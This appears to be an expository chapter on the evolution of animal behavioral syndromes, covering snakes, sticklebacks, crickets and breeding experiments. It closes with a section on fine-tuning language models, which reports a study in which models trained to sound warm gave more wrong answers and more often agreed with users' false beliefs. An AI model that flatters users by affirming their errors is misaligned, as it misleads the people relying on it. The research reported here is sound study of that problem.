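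Brodie suspected that predators' eyesight was the reason. Stripes give the eye no fixed point to follow, so a moving striped snake seems slower than it is, and can seem still if it crawls slowly. Spots or blotches make movement easy to see, so a spotted snake may do better to change direction suddenly and rely on camouflage.

Brodie (1992) tested this idea in *Correlational Selection for Color Pattern and Antipredator Behavior in the Garter Snake* with 646 snakes born in the laboratory to 126 females from a clearing in Oregon. In their first six days he measured each one's sprint speed, how far it crawled before it turned to a defensive display, and how many times it reversed direction. He also scored its stripes. He then marked the snakes, released them in the clearing, and searched for them on 89 days over three years. He counted the 101 he found again as survivors of their first year.

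None of the four traits affected survival by itself, but the combination of stripes and reversals did. Snakes survived best with many stripes and few reversals, or few stripes and many reversals. The cross-product gradient was −0.268 (standard error 0.097), with traits measured in standard deviations. Ignoring the smaller terms, this means Brodie would recapture roughly one in five snakes that were one standard deviation above average in one trait and one below in the other, compared with about one in nine that were one standard deviation above average in both.

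The statistical support is moderate. Ordinary regression is poorly suited to a yes-or-no outcome such as survival, so Brodie checked the result with logistic regression. The pairing was the only one of 14 terms with a p-value below 0.05, but correcting for 14 tests raised that value to 0.15. This correction may be too harsh, because he had predicted this pairing in advance. Adding all the cross-product terms as a group significantly improved the model, but adding the single-trait terms did not.

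Recapture is an imperfect measure of survival, since a missing snake may have moved away or hidden. Brodie found no marked snakes in nearby clearings, which makes it less likely that the missing snakes had moved away. If stripes fool people as they fool birds, he would have missed more of the snakes that birds miss, and selection would be stronger than he estimated.

Selection of this kind also affects how much variation a population keeps. For two traits under correlational selection alone, Brodie gives the change in their genetic covariance within a generation as

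ΔG₁₂ = γ₁₂(G₁₂² + G₁₁G₂₂),

and the change in the first trait's genetic variance as 2G₁₁G₁₂γ₁₂. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6. Correlational selection of 0.2 raises the covariance to 0.87 and the variances to 1.24. Selection of −0.2, which opposes the existing correlation, lowers the covariance to 0.33 and the variances to 0.76. Breaking up a correlation therefore also uses up some of the variation that selection needs. In the snakes, the genetic correlation and the selection are both negative, so selection should help to preserve the correlation and the variety of patterns.

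However, the snakes' fitness surface is shaped like a saddle, with the highest fitness at two opposite corners, so a population near the middle should not stay there. If 60 percent of the imaginary fish happen to be aggressive, for example, bold fish have an average fitness of 1.04 and shy fish 0.96. Boldness becomes more common, which in turn favors aggression, until nearly every fish is bold and aggressive and too little variation remains for a syndrome.

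Something must therefore keep both types in the population. Brodie suggests that predators may be worse at catching whichever combination is rare. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, and there is good evidence for it in other species. In fruit flies, one gene determines whether a larva roams widely for food (a "rover") or feeds in one place (a "sitter"), and each type does best when it is rare. No one has shown that this kind of selection acts on the snakes, and Brodie did not rule out that pleiotropic mutations created the correlation, rather than selection for the combination.

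### Stickleback lakes with and without a competitor

A snake cannot change its stripes, so its escape behavior has to fit them. A correlation between two behaviors is harder to explain this way, because an animal might adjust both. Comparing populations, as biologists have done with three-spined sticklebacks, can help show whether the environment favors a combination. Peiman and Robinson (2012), in *Diversifying and correlational selection on behavior toward conspecific and heterospecific competitors*, compared brook sticklebacks (*Culaea inconstans*) in six small Ontario lakes, only three of which also contain a competitor, the ninespine stickleback.

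If one mechanism governs behavior toward both species, fish that are aggressive toward their own kind should also be aggressive toward ninespines, even in lakes where they have never met one. If competition has favored the combination, the correlation should be stronger in lakes with ninespines. Peiman and Robinson put each wild-caught fish in its own tub and showed it an intruder of each species in a clear cylinder, at least four hours apart. Of 332 fish, 150 approached both. The researchers statistically combined eight measurements into scores for aggression, sociability (mainly how often the fish turned toward the intruder and how soon it approached) and activity. The table gives the correlation between a fish's scores toward the two species.

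| Lake | Ninespines | Fish | Aggression | Sociability | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armitage | none | 22 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Bea | none | 27 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Dewhirst | none | 19 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Lallan | very few | 41 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Rozon | more | 18 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Garrison | about three times as many as Rozon | 23 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The correlations between how fish behaved toward their own species and toward ninespines were all positive, even in lakes without ninespines, where selection cannot have favored any particular behavior toward them. For aggression, the correlation was no stronger where ninespines lived (an average of 0.40, compared with 0.53 elsewhere). Lakes whose fish were more aggressive toward their own species also tended to have fish that were more aggressive toward ninespines (r = 0.80, p = 0.055). Aggression toward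 the two species therefore seems to come from a shared mechanism.

For sociability, by contrast, the correlation averaged 0.63 in the lakes with ninespines and 0.44 in the others, which Peiman and Robinson interpret as a possible sign of correlational selection. They suggest that sociable fish may gain information by approaching intruders of both species, while less sociable fish avoid the drawbacks of any encounter. Across the three lakes, the correlation is also strongest where ninespines are most common, which fits this interpretation.

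The difference is weak evidence, though. Lallan and Bea have the same correlation, although only Lallan has ninespines. If we treat the fish as independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The lakes with ninespines also have creek chub, shiners, suckers and sculpins, which the other lakes lack, so another species could be responsible. Peiman and Robinson tested each fish only once with each intruder, and the fish were wild and may have learned from earlier encounters. They did not measure fitness, and they say that direct tests of it are necessary before anyone can conclude that selection favors the combination.

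### Do selection and genetic correlations match?

If correlational selection generally builds genetic correlations, then across many species and traits, the selection gradient for a pair of traits should have the same sign as their genetic correlation, and stronger gradients should go with stronger correlations. Derek Roff and Daphne Fairbairn tested both predictions in *A test of the hypothesis that correlational selection generates genetic correlations* (2012), a meta-analysis of published selection gradients, and the results were consistent with them.

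This is the broadest support for the adaptive account's central claim, but researchers often look for correlational selection where they already know of a correlation, as Brodie did, and they may be more likely to publish a gradient with the expected sign. Svensson et al. count only one meta-analysis of correlational selection itself by 2021, and Brodie had attributed the shortage of estimates to the large samples they require.

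The match is also weak evidence of how much of a genetic correlation selection has built. In the imaginary fish, a gradient of 0.2 on unlinked genes produced a correlation of about 0.19. Gradients of this size could not by themselves maintain the genetic correlations, averaging about 0.5, that Roff found for body measurements and life-history traits. Selection may have built those correlations through linked genes or modifiers, or it may merely have kept the links that happened to be useful among the many that pleiotropic mutations create.

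### Animals with more to lose

Correlational selection explains why a combination of behaviors can be beneficial, but not why boldness and aggression should go together. In *Life-history trade-offs favour the evolution of animal personalities*, Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues (2007) derive this combination from how much an animal would lose by dying. An animal likely to have many future young should avoid danger of every kind, while one likely to have few should accept it. Boldness toward predators and aggression toward rivals are both dangerous, so they should occur in the same animals.

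In the model, animals differ in their prospects because they make different choices early in life. Some explore their surroundings thoroughly, which leaves less time and energy to reproduce in the first year but improves their chance of a good territory later. Others explore superficially and reproduce more in the first year. Good territories are limited, so the benefit of thorough exploration falls as more animals do it.

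In a simplified example, superficial explorers have 3 young this year and 1 next year. Thorough explorers have 1 this year, and next year they share the good territories, which produce 1.5 young for every animal in the population. If half the population explores thoroughly, each thorough explorer has 3 young next year, and both types have 4 in all. If three-quarters explore thoroughly, each has only 2 next year and does worse than a superficial explorer. If a third do, each has 4.5 and does better. Selection therefore keeps both types in the population.

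Suppose that feeding near a predator would add 0.2 young this year but carries a 10 percent chance of death before the next breeding season. A superficial explorer that expects 1 young in later years would lose 0.1 young on average, so feeding there benefits it. A thorough explorer that expects 3 would lose 0.3 and should stay away. A fight over food that adds 0.25 young with the same chance of death would also benefit only the superficial explorer. Selection should therefore make superficial explorers bold and aggressive and thorough ones shy and placid, even if separate genes control each behavior.

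Wolf and colleagues simulated the evolution of these behaviors and checked mathematically whether animals with other strategies could invade. They found that differences between individuals that persist across contexts are stable under a broad range of conditions. According to National Geographic's *The evolution of animal personalities*, a version of the model in which many genes affect each behavior produced a continuous range of types instead of two.

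The main objection is that the differences between bold and cautious animals may not last. A bold animal that survives its risks gains food or territory, so it has more to lose and should become more careful. A cautious animal forgoes these gains, and its advantage shrinks. McElreath, Luttbeg and colleagues (2007) argued that this negative feedback would tend to erase the differences in long-lived animals, because the two types have more time to converge. They called for models that compare it with positive feedback, in which an animal's behavior reinforces the state that led to it. Other critics argued that two types emerge only if the trade-off between exploring and reproducing has a suitable strength. Wolf and colleagues replied that their model's short life history was a simplification and that the same logic applies to longer lives. They accepted that the model's limits still had to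 be mapped.

Their later chapter describes several kinds of positive feedback. An animal that has learned to recognize predators can feed in dangerous places at less risk, so it has more reason to keep feeding there. A strong animal wins more food and grows stronger. Winning or losing a contest can also affect later ones. A survey of many species found that earlier winners are almost twice as likely to win again, while earlier losers are less than a fifth as likely to win, even against new opponents. Such feedback can make small early differences persist without the trade-off between present and future young.

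The trade-off between current and future reproduction is uncertain. Chang et al. (2024) note that it is hard to observe in animals, in part because laboratory animals usually have unlimited food, and recommend looking for it in genetic correlations between life-history traits. A trade-off would make these correlations negative, but Roff's 1996 review found that they were positive overall. If some animals simply reproduce more both now and later, the ones with better prospects should still be more cautious. But selection should then favor those animals until the differences disappear, so the model would no longer explain why both types persist.

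Some known syndromes also fit the model's predictions poorly. Wolf has suggested that animals that invest heavily in the present may also be more likely to guard their nests and care for their young. But in Duckworth's western bluebirds, the fierce nest defenders provided poorly for their young.

If animals follow a rule based on their prospects rather than having a fixed hormonal type, an animal that suddenly gains a good territory should become more cautious toward both predators and rivals.

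### Helpers that stay and helpers that leave

Social life may create similar differences. Young helpers in the cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher* can wait in their home territory and perhaps inherit it, or leave early and breed elsewhere. Bergmüller and Taborsky predict that each path favors its own set of behaviors. A helper that stays must "pay rent" to the dominant pair by doing upkeep, such as digging sand out of the shelter, and has little reason to explore. A helper that plans to leave should explore to find a vacancy and be ready to defend its own territory.

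This argument is verbal, not mathematical. It assumes that the two paths favor different behaviors, that switching between them reduces fitness enough to make specializing worthwhile, and that neither path is always better. Bergmüller and Taborsky tested the predicted correlations in 12 or 13 immature fish, depending on the test. On three occasions, they counted how many of ten flowerpot halves each fish explored in 15 minutes. They also recorded threats toward an intruder of the same size and digging in a shelter covered with sand, first with a dominant pair in the tank and again a week later without the pair.

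Fish that explored more also threatened the intruder more (a correlation of 0.71). With only 12 fish, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Digging was unrelated to exploration (−0.02), contrary to the prediction. Fish that dug more threatened less when the dominants were present (−0.69), but not when they were absent (0.38, not significantly different from zero).

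A shared tendency toward boldness could explain the positive correlation, so the negative one is more informative. If it arises because helpers work in return for being allowed to stay, it should appear only when dominants are present, and it did. However, the dominants were always present in the first test and absent in the second, so the correlation might have disappeared because the fish had become familiar with the procedure. Bergmüller and Taborsky did not measure fitness, and they took the fish from their groups before any had visibly chosen to stay or leave. Following helpers in intact groups would show whether the early explorers leave, and whether they then do as well as those that wait.

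The reasoning also assumes that helpers cannot fully separate aggression in one setting from aggression in another. Bergmüller and Taborsky expect that helpers who stay will defend the territory less, because aggression toward intruders might carry over into fights within the group. A fish that could threaten intruders without becoming more aggressive toward its group would not have to give up defense to stay. In this account, selection favors two sets of behaviors partly because of this constraint.

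## Tests in animals that separate constraint from adaptation

As the cichlid helpers show, constraint and adaptation are hard to distinguish by argument alone, because selection and a shared mechanism may both have shaped the same syndrome. Biologists have looked for evidence by comparing populations, changing animals' surroundings during their lives, and breeding animals selectively. These methods address somewhat different questions, which explains some of the disagreement among the results.

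### Sticklebacks with and without predators

Three-spined sticklebacks (*Gasterosteus aculeatus*) are useful for comparing populations because they live in many separate lakes, ponds and streams, some with predatory fish and some without. In 2005 Alison Bell compared two populations, using families of fish to estimate genetic as well as phenotypic correlations. In 2007 Niels Dingemanse and colleagues compared twelve. Both studies looked for a syndrome linking boldness, aggression and activity. According to *Structural consistency of behavioural syndromes* (2012), a guppy study that reviews this work, the syndrome appeared in populations under heavy predation but not where predators were few or absent.

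The adaptive account predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain by a mechanism that binds the behaviors in every member of the species. The study of twelve populations is much stronger evidence that predators are involved. If two populations differ, the one with more predators will have the stronger correlation half the time by chance. With twelve populations split evenly, all six with predators would have stronger correlations than all six without them only once in 924 times by chance. But the predators lived in the larger ponds, so something else about large ponds could be responsible.

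Comparisons of this kind also do not show how the difference arose. Garamszegi, Markó and colleagues (2015) point out in *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations* that populations can differ because selection has changed their genes, because each fish adjusts to the place it lives in, or both. They instead followed one population, the male collared flycatchers in nest boxes near Budapest, for eight breeding seasons. Each spring they timed how long a male stayed away from a nest box with an unfamiliar object on it and how soon he attacked a caged rival, and measured how close a person could come before he fled.

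In the flycatchers, the raw correlation between avoiding novelty and attacking slowly was positive in some years and negative in others, while the other two correlations were always positive. The shifts were associated with changes in the population's density and age. Garamszegi and colleagues present this link as exploratory because they tested four possible causes on only eight years of data. Few males appeared in more than one season, so the shifts could as easily reflect which birds were present as changes in any bird's behavior. Either way, a biologist who tested the flycatchers in two different years might have mistaken them for two populations with different syndromes.

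Raising sticklebacks in the same laboratory conditions avoids part of this problem. *Extensive Behavioural Divergence following Colonisation of the Freshwater Environment in Threespine Sticklebacks* compared young fish of marine and freshwater origin that had been raised this way and had never met a predator. The freshwater fish were more aggressive, more active and less social. If one mechanism set both boldness and aggression, they should also have been bolder, but the two groups took equally long to resume feeding after a model heron or sculpin frightened them. With about 35 fish in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it does show that a population's average aggression can change a good deal while its boldness changes little or not at all.

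The freshwater fish were both more aggressive and less social, which might suggest that the two tendencies conflict within each animal. Lacasse and Aubin-Horth (2014), in *Population-dependent conflict between individual sociability and aggressiveness*, looked for this conflict among individuals and found it in only one of two populations. Dingemanse, Barber and colleagues, in *Quantitative genetics of behavioural reaction norms*, found a similar inconsistency in more than 1,000 sticklebacks of known parentage. They measured how much each fish explored an unfamiliar place and how its exploration changed over the next few hours. The genetic correlation between initial exploration and this change varied among populations. Both measures come from one behavior, so the result concerns the link between personality and plasticity more than a syndrome, but it is evidence that such genetic links differ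 among sticklebacks.

### Crickets that share a genetic structure

The strongest evidence for the constraint account comes from the field cricket *Gryllus integer*. In *Behavioural syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture*, Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2020) argue that only genetic correlations can properly test constraint against adaptation, and that earlier genetic comparisons had covered at most two populations. They collected about 50 females from each of four places in California, Arizona and New Mexico, about 200 to 1,570 kilometers apart, and bred their descendants in the laboratory.

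Royauté and colleagues mated each male cricket to several females where possible. Comparing half siblings that share only a father avoids the bias in estimates from full siblings. They tested 946 crickets over three generations. They timed how long each one took to leave a shelter, then filmed it in an open arena and again on paper soaked with the droppings of leopard geckos, which eat crickets. They estimated a G matrix for each population from seven measures.

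If a population's inherited variation is pictured as a cloud of points, the cloud's long axis is the direction with the most variation. These axes should point the same way in all four populations if pleiotropy produces the syndrome, but should differ wherever selection differs if selection produced the syndrome separately in each place. The table gives the alignment between each pair of axes, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction).

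| | Dunnigan, California | Aguila, Arizona | Socorro, New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguila, Arizona | 0.89 | | |
| Socorro, New Mexico | 0.59 | 0.77 | |
| Las Cruces, New Mexico | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Two of the six alignments, 0.89 and 0.77, differ significantly from zero. Las Cruces is the exception, with a long axis no closer to the others than expected by chance, even though Socorro is only about 200 kilometers away. Two random directions among seven traits would have an average alignment of about 0.31.

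Royauté and colleagues also base their conclusion on a broader comparison. Three directions shared by the four populations account for most of the genetic variation. Each population's long axis, the combination of traits that varies most genetically, lies almost wholly within the space defined by these directions. In Las Cruces, it lines up best with the second shared direction (0.81) instead of the first. The crickets therefore vary genetically in the same few ways in all four populations, but the combination that varies most is not the same in all of them. This is a weaker result than a single syndrome common to all four, because two populations can share a space and still have quite different correlations within it.

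The choice of traits also makes some similarity likely. Six of the seven measures describe how a cricket walks around a small arena, such as how far and how steadily it moves. Genes for general activity would link those measures in any population. Comparing aggression with parental care, or feeding with mating, would be a harder test of the claim that behaviors with different functions are constrained to evolve together.

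Royauté and colleagues acknowledge that similar selection in all four places could also have produced a shared structure. The populations face different numbers of predators and parasites, which makes this less likely but still possible. They also report that the populations' average behaviors have diverged mainly in the directions with the most shared genetic variation, which suggests that the syndrome has influenced the direction of evolution. This doesn't prove that the syndrome has kept any population from a better combination of behaviors, because averages that drift at random also change fastest in the directions with the most genetic variation.

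In a later preprint on the same species, however, *Sex-specific behavioral syndromes allow the independent evolution of behavioral dimorphism*, Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann report that male and female crickets have different syndromes. Since the sexes share nearly all their genes, the links between behaviors must depend on the body in which the genes act. If so, sex hormones or the genes that respond to them may be able to loosen a link that looks fixed when data from both sexes are pooled.

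The similarity extends to other crickets. Dalos, Royauté and colleagues (2022), in *Phylogenetic conservation of behavioural variation and behavioural syndromes*, compared exploration and the response to gecko droppings in five species and found that closer relatives behaved more alike, both on average and in how their behaviors varied together. The comparison is rough because two of the species had samples of only 16 and 21 crickets, far too few to estimate a correlation well, and because some crickets had grown up in the wild and others in the laboratory. Related species may also resemble each other because they live in similar ways, which would be an adaptive explanation for the pattern.

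### Exposing one group of fish to trout

Measuring the same animals before and after a change can reveal how a correlation arises. In 2007 Alison Bell and Andrew Sih measured boldness and aggression in sticklebacks, exposed the fish to live trout that ate some of them, and then measured the survivors. The two behaviors were uncorrelated before the exposure and correlated afterward, so predation had produced the syndrome within a single generation.

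The trout might have produced the correlation by eating mainly the fish whose traits did not fit it, or the survivors might have changed their behavior. The final correlation alone does not show which happened, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that there are 200 fish, 50 of each combination (bold and aggressive, bold and placid, shy and aggressive, shy and placid), and that the trout eat 100.

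| | Matched survivors (bold and aggressive, or shy and placid) | Mismatched survivors | Survivors' correlation after the trout | Same survivors' correlation before the trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout eat 80% of mismatched fish and 20% of matched fish | 80 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trout eat at random, then 30 of the 50 mismatched survivors change one behavior | 80 | 20 | 0.6 | 0 |

Only the survivors' earlier scores distinguish selective predation from changes in individual behavior. *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior* (McPherson, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes Bell and Sih's experiment as evidence of both, because the trout selectively removed some types of fish and the fish also adjusted their behavior. Dingemanse et al. (2020) use the individual patterns in that experiment to explain why stickleback populations at low risk have weak correlations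 while those at high risk have strong ones. Fish differ in how much they change when danger increases, so their rank order changes too. A fish that is among the boldest in safe water may be only average when a trout is nearby, and the ranks for boldness and aggression can match under risk without matching in safety.

Selective death and adjustment by survivors both count against a link that forces boldness and aggression to match in all conditions, but they have different consequences for evolution. If selective death creates a correlation of 0.6 and each behavior depends on its own unlinked gene, the offspring would show a correlation of at most 0.3, because recombination halves it. If the survivors adjusted their behavior instead, their offspring would inherit only the tendency to adjust in the same way when trout appear, not the correlation itself. A stickleback lake with trout could then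 show a syndrome in every generation without differing genetically from a lake without trout.

Plasticity does not rule out shared genes either because, as Dochtermann and Dingemanse point out, a gene's effects can depend on the environment. Fish with different variants of one gene might differ in both boldness and aggression when trout are near, but in neither when the water is safe. The experiment therefore rules out a constraint that holds in every environment, but not one that holds only in some.

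### Lagoons and forest pools

Other species have not shown the same effect of predators. Sommer-Trembo, Petry and colleagues (2017), in *Predation risk and abiotic habitat parameters affect personality traits in extremophile populations*, studied *Poecilia vivipara*, a livebearing fish, in six coastal lagoons in Brazil. They tested 178 wild females twice, 14 to 16 hours apart, for boldness (how soon a fish left a shelter), activity and time spent near a shoal. The correlations among these traits varied widely from lagoon to lagoon in both strength and direction, with no obvious connection to predators or any other feature of the lagoons that the researchers considered.

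They also caught other females from four of the lagoons and kept them for at least three months in uniform tanks with no predators. Differences in the lagoons' average behavior largely vanished. The wild fish had evidently been responding to local conditions, above all the clarity of the water, and most of the apparent divergence among populations was plasticity. The comparison is much weaker evidence about how the correlations responded, because the two sets of tests used different fish and the laboratory groups from two lagoons had only 10 and 11 females. The wild data are also a limited test of the effect of predators, because three lagoons had many and three had few. Even if all three high-risk lagoons had shown stronger correlations than the others, chance would have produced that result one time in 20.

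McPherson and colleagues studied tadpoles of the poison frog *Allobates femoralis* on a river island in French Guiana, where dragonfly larvae live in only some of the small pools. They measured how far each tadpole swam in an unfamiliar dish and how soon it came out from under a cover on four consecutive days. They tested 48 tadpoles from pools with dragonfly larvae and 169 from pools without.

Based on the stickleback results, they predicted stronger correlations in the exposed tadpoles. The exposed tadpoles did move less, hide longer at first and differ more from one another. But the correlation between moving farther and coming out sooner was significant only in the pools without predators, and the correlations in the two groups did not differ significantly. This doesn't show that predators broke up a syndrome, because a correlation of the same true size could easily be significant among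 the 169 tadpoles without predators and not among the 48 exposed to them.

The pools with dragonfly larvae also held fewer of the tested tadpoles, about 6.5 on average compared with about 54 in the pools without them, so the safer tadpoles may have faced far more competition for food. McPherson and colleagues tested tadpoles only after they had lived with the predators, so selective death and altered behavior could have shifted the correlation in opposite directions and hidden each other's effects. They also did not measure aggression, which was central to the stickleback work. Their study gives no reason to doubt that trout changed the sticklebacks, but it is one more reason not to assume that danger generally causes behaviors to become correlated.

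### Breeding for one behavior

Breeding experiments can test directly whether selecting for one behavior also changes others through inherited links. The best-known of these experiments on animal personality used great tits (*Parus major*) in the Netherlands. Researchers including Piet Drent and Kees van Oers bred some lines for fast or slow exploration, scored by how readily a young bird moved around an unfamiliar room, and others for high or low risk-taking. Selection on either trait also changed other behaviors. For example, birds from the fast-exploring lines took more risks. Lande's equation predicts this kind of correlated response.

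Two such experiments can be combined to estimate the genetic correlation. When breeders select on behavior A, they record how much B changes for each unit of change in A; when they select on B, they record how much A changes for each unit of change in B. The genetic correlation is the square root of the product:

r = √[(change in B ÷ change in A, selecting on A) × (change in A ÷ change in B, selecting on B)]

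If the two ratios are 0.5 and 0.72, for example, their product is 0.36 and the correlation is the square root, 0.6. Selected lines descend from few parents, so their behaviors also diverge by chance. With only one fast line and one slow line, any unrelated behavior will differ in the expected direction half the time. A large difference between the estimates from separate pairs of lines would suggest that chance affected the results.

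Early evidence for a correlated response to selection in zebra finches is weak. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* used birds from the first generation of lines selected on single behaviors. Some lines, including the one bred for low exploration, were less bold as subadults, which might be a correlated response. But the effect disappeared when the researchers removed scores at the top and bottom limits of the tests, and boldness was not repeatable in these finches.

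Even a clear correlated response is limited evidence for a lasting constraint, because the great tit lines would have responded the same way whether the cause was pleiotropy or linkage disequilibrium. Breeders have to select against the correlation to find out whether it can be broken.

### Breeding against a correlation

The clearest experiments of this kind were done on insect wings. The butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, in which selection uncoupled development time from wing pattern, has several eyespots whose sizes are genetically correlated. In 2002 Patrícia Beldade and colleagues selected for butterflies in which two forewing eyespots were both larger, both smaller, or either one larger and the other smaller. The eyespots responded in every direction, including the two that opposed the correlation.

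Selection on the color of the same eyespots gave a different result. In 2008 Cerisse Allen, working with Beldade and others, selected on the proportions of black and gold in pairs of eyespots. These proportions were about as strongly correlated as the sizes had been. Selection readily changed both eyespots in the same direction, but it could not make one blacker and the other more golden. Size and color probably responded differently because each eyespot's size depends on a signal released at its own center, while its color depends on how the tissue of the whole wing responds to that signal. Two correlations that look the same in a G matrix can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to break, which seriously limits what estimates such as the 33 percent constraint can tell us about any one pair of behaviors.

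Selection can also alter the proportions of fruit fly wings. In 2015 Geir Bolstad and colleagues selected on the relationship between wing shape and wing size, which is nearly the same in 111 related species. In 26 generations they pushed it to the edge of the range found among those species, but it quickly returned toward its old value when they stopped selecting. The breakup of linkage disequilibrium explained only a small part of this return, and the researchers suspect that the genes involved had harmful effects on other, unmeasured traits.

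Breeding female fishing spiders that are fierce toward prey and gentle toward suitors would not be enough to rule out a constraint. If the genes that separated the two behaviors also slowed the spiders' growth or weakened their eggs, natural selection in a pond would reverse the change. An experiment that separates two behaviors should therefore continue after artificial selection stops, and should record survival and reproduction as well as behavior.

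Such experiments on behavior are scarce. Dochtermann and Dingemanse wrote in 2013 that biologists still needed them to learn whether syndromes impose long-term limits. A simpler first step would be to let animals from a population with a syndrome breed at random in the laboratory. A correlation that selection had built from unlinked genes should nearly vanish within five generations, while one that came from pleiotropy or from genes very close together on a chromosome would hardly change. Researchers could then select against the correlations that remained, which would take longer.

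### How long a constraint lasts

Part of the disagreement between the stickleback and cricket results concerns timescale. A syndrome that has not prevented evolution in the long run, as in the sticklebacks, may still have slowed it for many generations.

The stronger the correlation, the longer the delay. Suppose selection pushes two equally variable behaviors in opposite directions with the same strength, and a change would take 20 generations if the behaviors were independent. With a genetic correlation of 0.6, as in the spider example, it would take 50 generations, and with 0.95 it would take 400. Sticklebacks usually breed when they are one or two years old, so these delays would last from several decades to several centuries.

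Sticklebacks that have lived in northern lakes since the end of the last ice age, more than 10,000 years ago, have had time to evolve away from even the strongest of these correlations, so comparing old populations would not reveal the delay. The delay would matter in a lake that people stocked with trout 30 years ago. Comparing populations that changed recently, at known dates, could measure it, as a study of Montana bluebirds did for a single behavior, aggression, which fell over five generations.

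The G matrix can also change, and the evidence on how quickly comes mostly from traits other than behavior. *Divergence in evolutionary potential of life history traits among wild populations* found that G matrices for life-history and body traits differ among ten wild populations of great tits across Europe, and that the life-history differences follow the climate. *A conserved genetic architecture among populations of the maize progenitor, teosinte* found a stable matrix among wild populations of teosinte and a very different one in traditional maize varieties. Predicted responses to selection in the two plants were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.15). Most of the change was in reproductive traits, and it affected the genetic variance of each trait more than the covariances between traits. This supports the view that covariances change more slowly.

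*Phenotypic stasis with genetic divergence* describes an experiment on behavior, in which laboratory populations of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* adapted to constant conditions for 140 generations and then continued for another 100. The researchers measured the worms' movement as six rates of switching between going forward, going backward and staying still. The genetics of these rates diverged while the behavior stayed much the same. A genetic structure can therefore change without a visible change in behavior, and populations that behave alike may respond differently when selection changes.

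The crickets are evidence against the claim that time always breaks up a syndrome, since three of the four populations still vary mostly along similar lines. Bell's stickleback data also support both sides of the timescale argument. Her two populations had different syndromes, so the links between the behaviors had changed since the populations separated. Yet in one of them, the existing genetic correlations were strong enough to reduce autonomy to about half.

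## How training one behavior in a language model shifts others

When breeders selected great tits for fast exploration, the birds also took more risks. Similarly, training a language model to respond differently to one kind of request can change its responses to unrelated requests.

A language model is a computer program that produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning, which comes later, uses far fewer examples, often questions paired with the kind of answer the developers want, and usually aims at one behavior, such as a friendlier tone. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the relation between two behaviors a behavioral coupling when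 fine-tuning on one also brings out the other.

### How far the comparison with animals goes

A side effect of fine-tuning resembles a correlated response to artificial selection, and the parts of the two experiments match up fairly well:

| Breeding experiment | Fine-tuning experiment |
|---|---|
| A line of animals before selection | A model before fine-tuning |
| The behavior that breeders select on | The behavior shown in the training examples |
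| A change in a behavior that breeders ignored | A change in a behavior that the examples do not show |
| A line bred in the opposite direction | A copy of the model trained on opposite examples |

A behavioral syndrome is a correlation across individuals, so the side effect of training a single model doesn't qualify, and neither would a link between behaviors in a single bluebird. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of a model on different data and correlate the results, but they would have created the differences among the copies. Language models also don't descend from animals, and no gene or hormone links a model's behaviors.

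Breeders choose among variants that already exist in a population, while fine-tuning changes a model's weights directly, with no recombination to separate two behaviors and no natural selection to reverse a harmful change. A breeder can also rank birds by exploration alone, but a training example is a whole piece of text, which may display several traits at once. A model that picks up a second behavior may therefore have learned it from the examples, even if the researchers did not intend to include it.

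### Warm models make more mistakes

Developers increasingly train chatbots to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this changes more than their tone. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 responses in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. The rewritten responses were more informal and empathetic, and validated the user more. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four other models on the rewritten responses.

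Ibrahim and colleagues compared each warm model with its original version on four sets of questions that have verifiable answers. They used 500 questions from each set except the disinformation set, which has only 125. The warm models gave more wrong answers on every set.

| Questions about | Increase in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
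| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, so the average increase of 7.4 points is substantial. The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, 10 to 30 points, probably for particular models or harder versions of the questions.

In those harder versions, the researchers added a sentence about the user. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed deference toward the model. The researchers also added wrong beliefs, such as a user's guess that London is the capital of France. Agreeing with such beliefs to please the user is called sycophancy. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals.

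The researchers ran several controls to test whether warmth caused the increase in errors. They checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in general, but four of the five warm models did about as well as their originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

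In the most informative control, which resembled breeding a line in the opposite direction, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than the originals', so neither the conversations nor fine-tuning itself explains the warm models' errors. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that warm and cold answers may still differ in ways other than warmth.

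Telling three of the original models to be warm, without further training, also tended to reduce their accuracy, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. This resembles a correlation within individuals, as when a fish becomes bolder and more aggressive whenever it is hungry. It suggests that warmth and inaccuracy were already linked in the models before fine-tuning.

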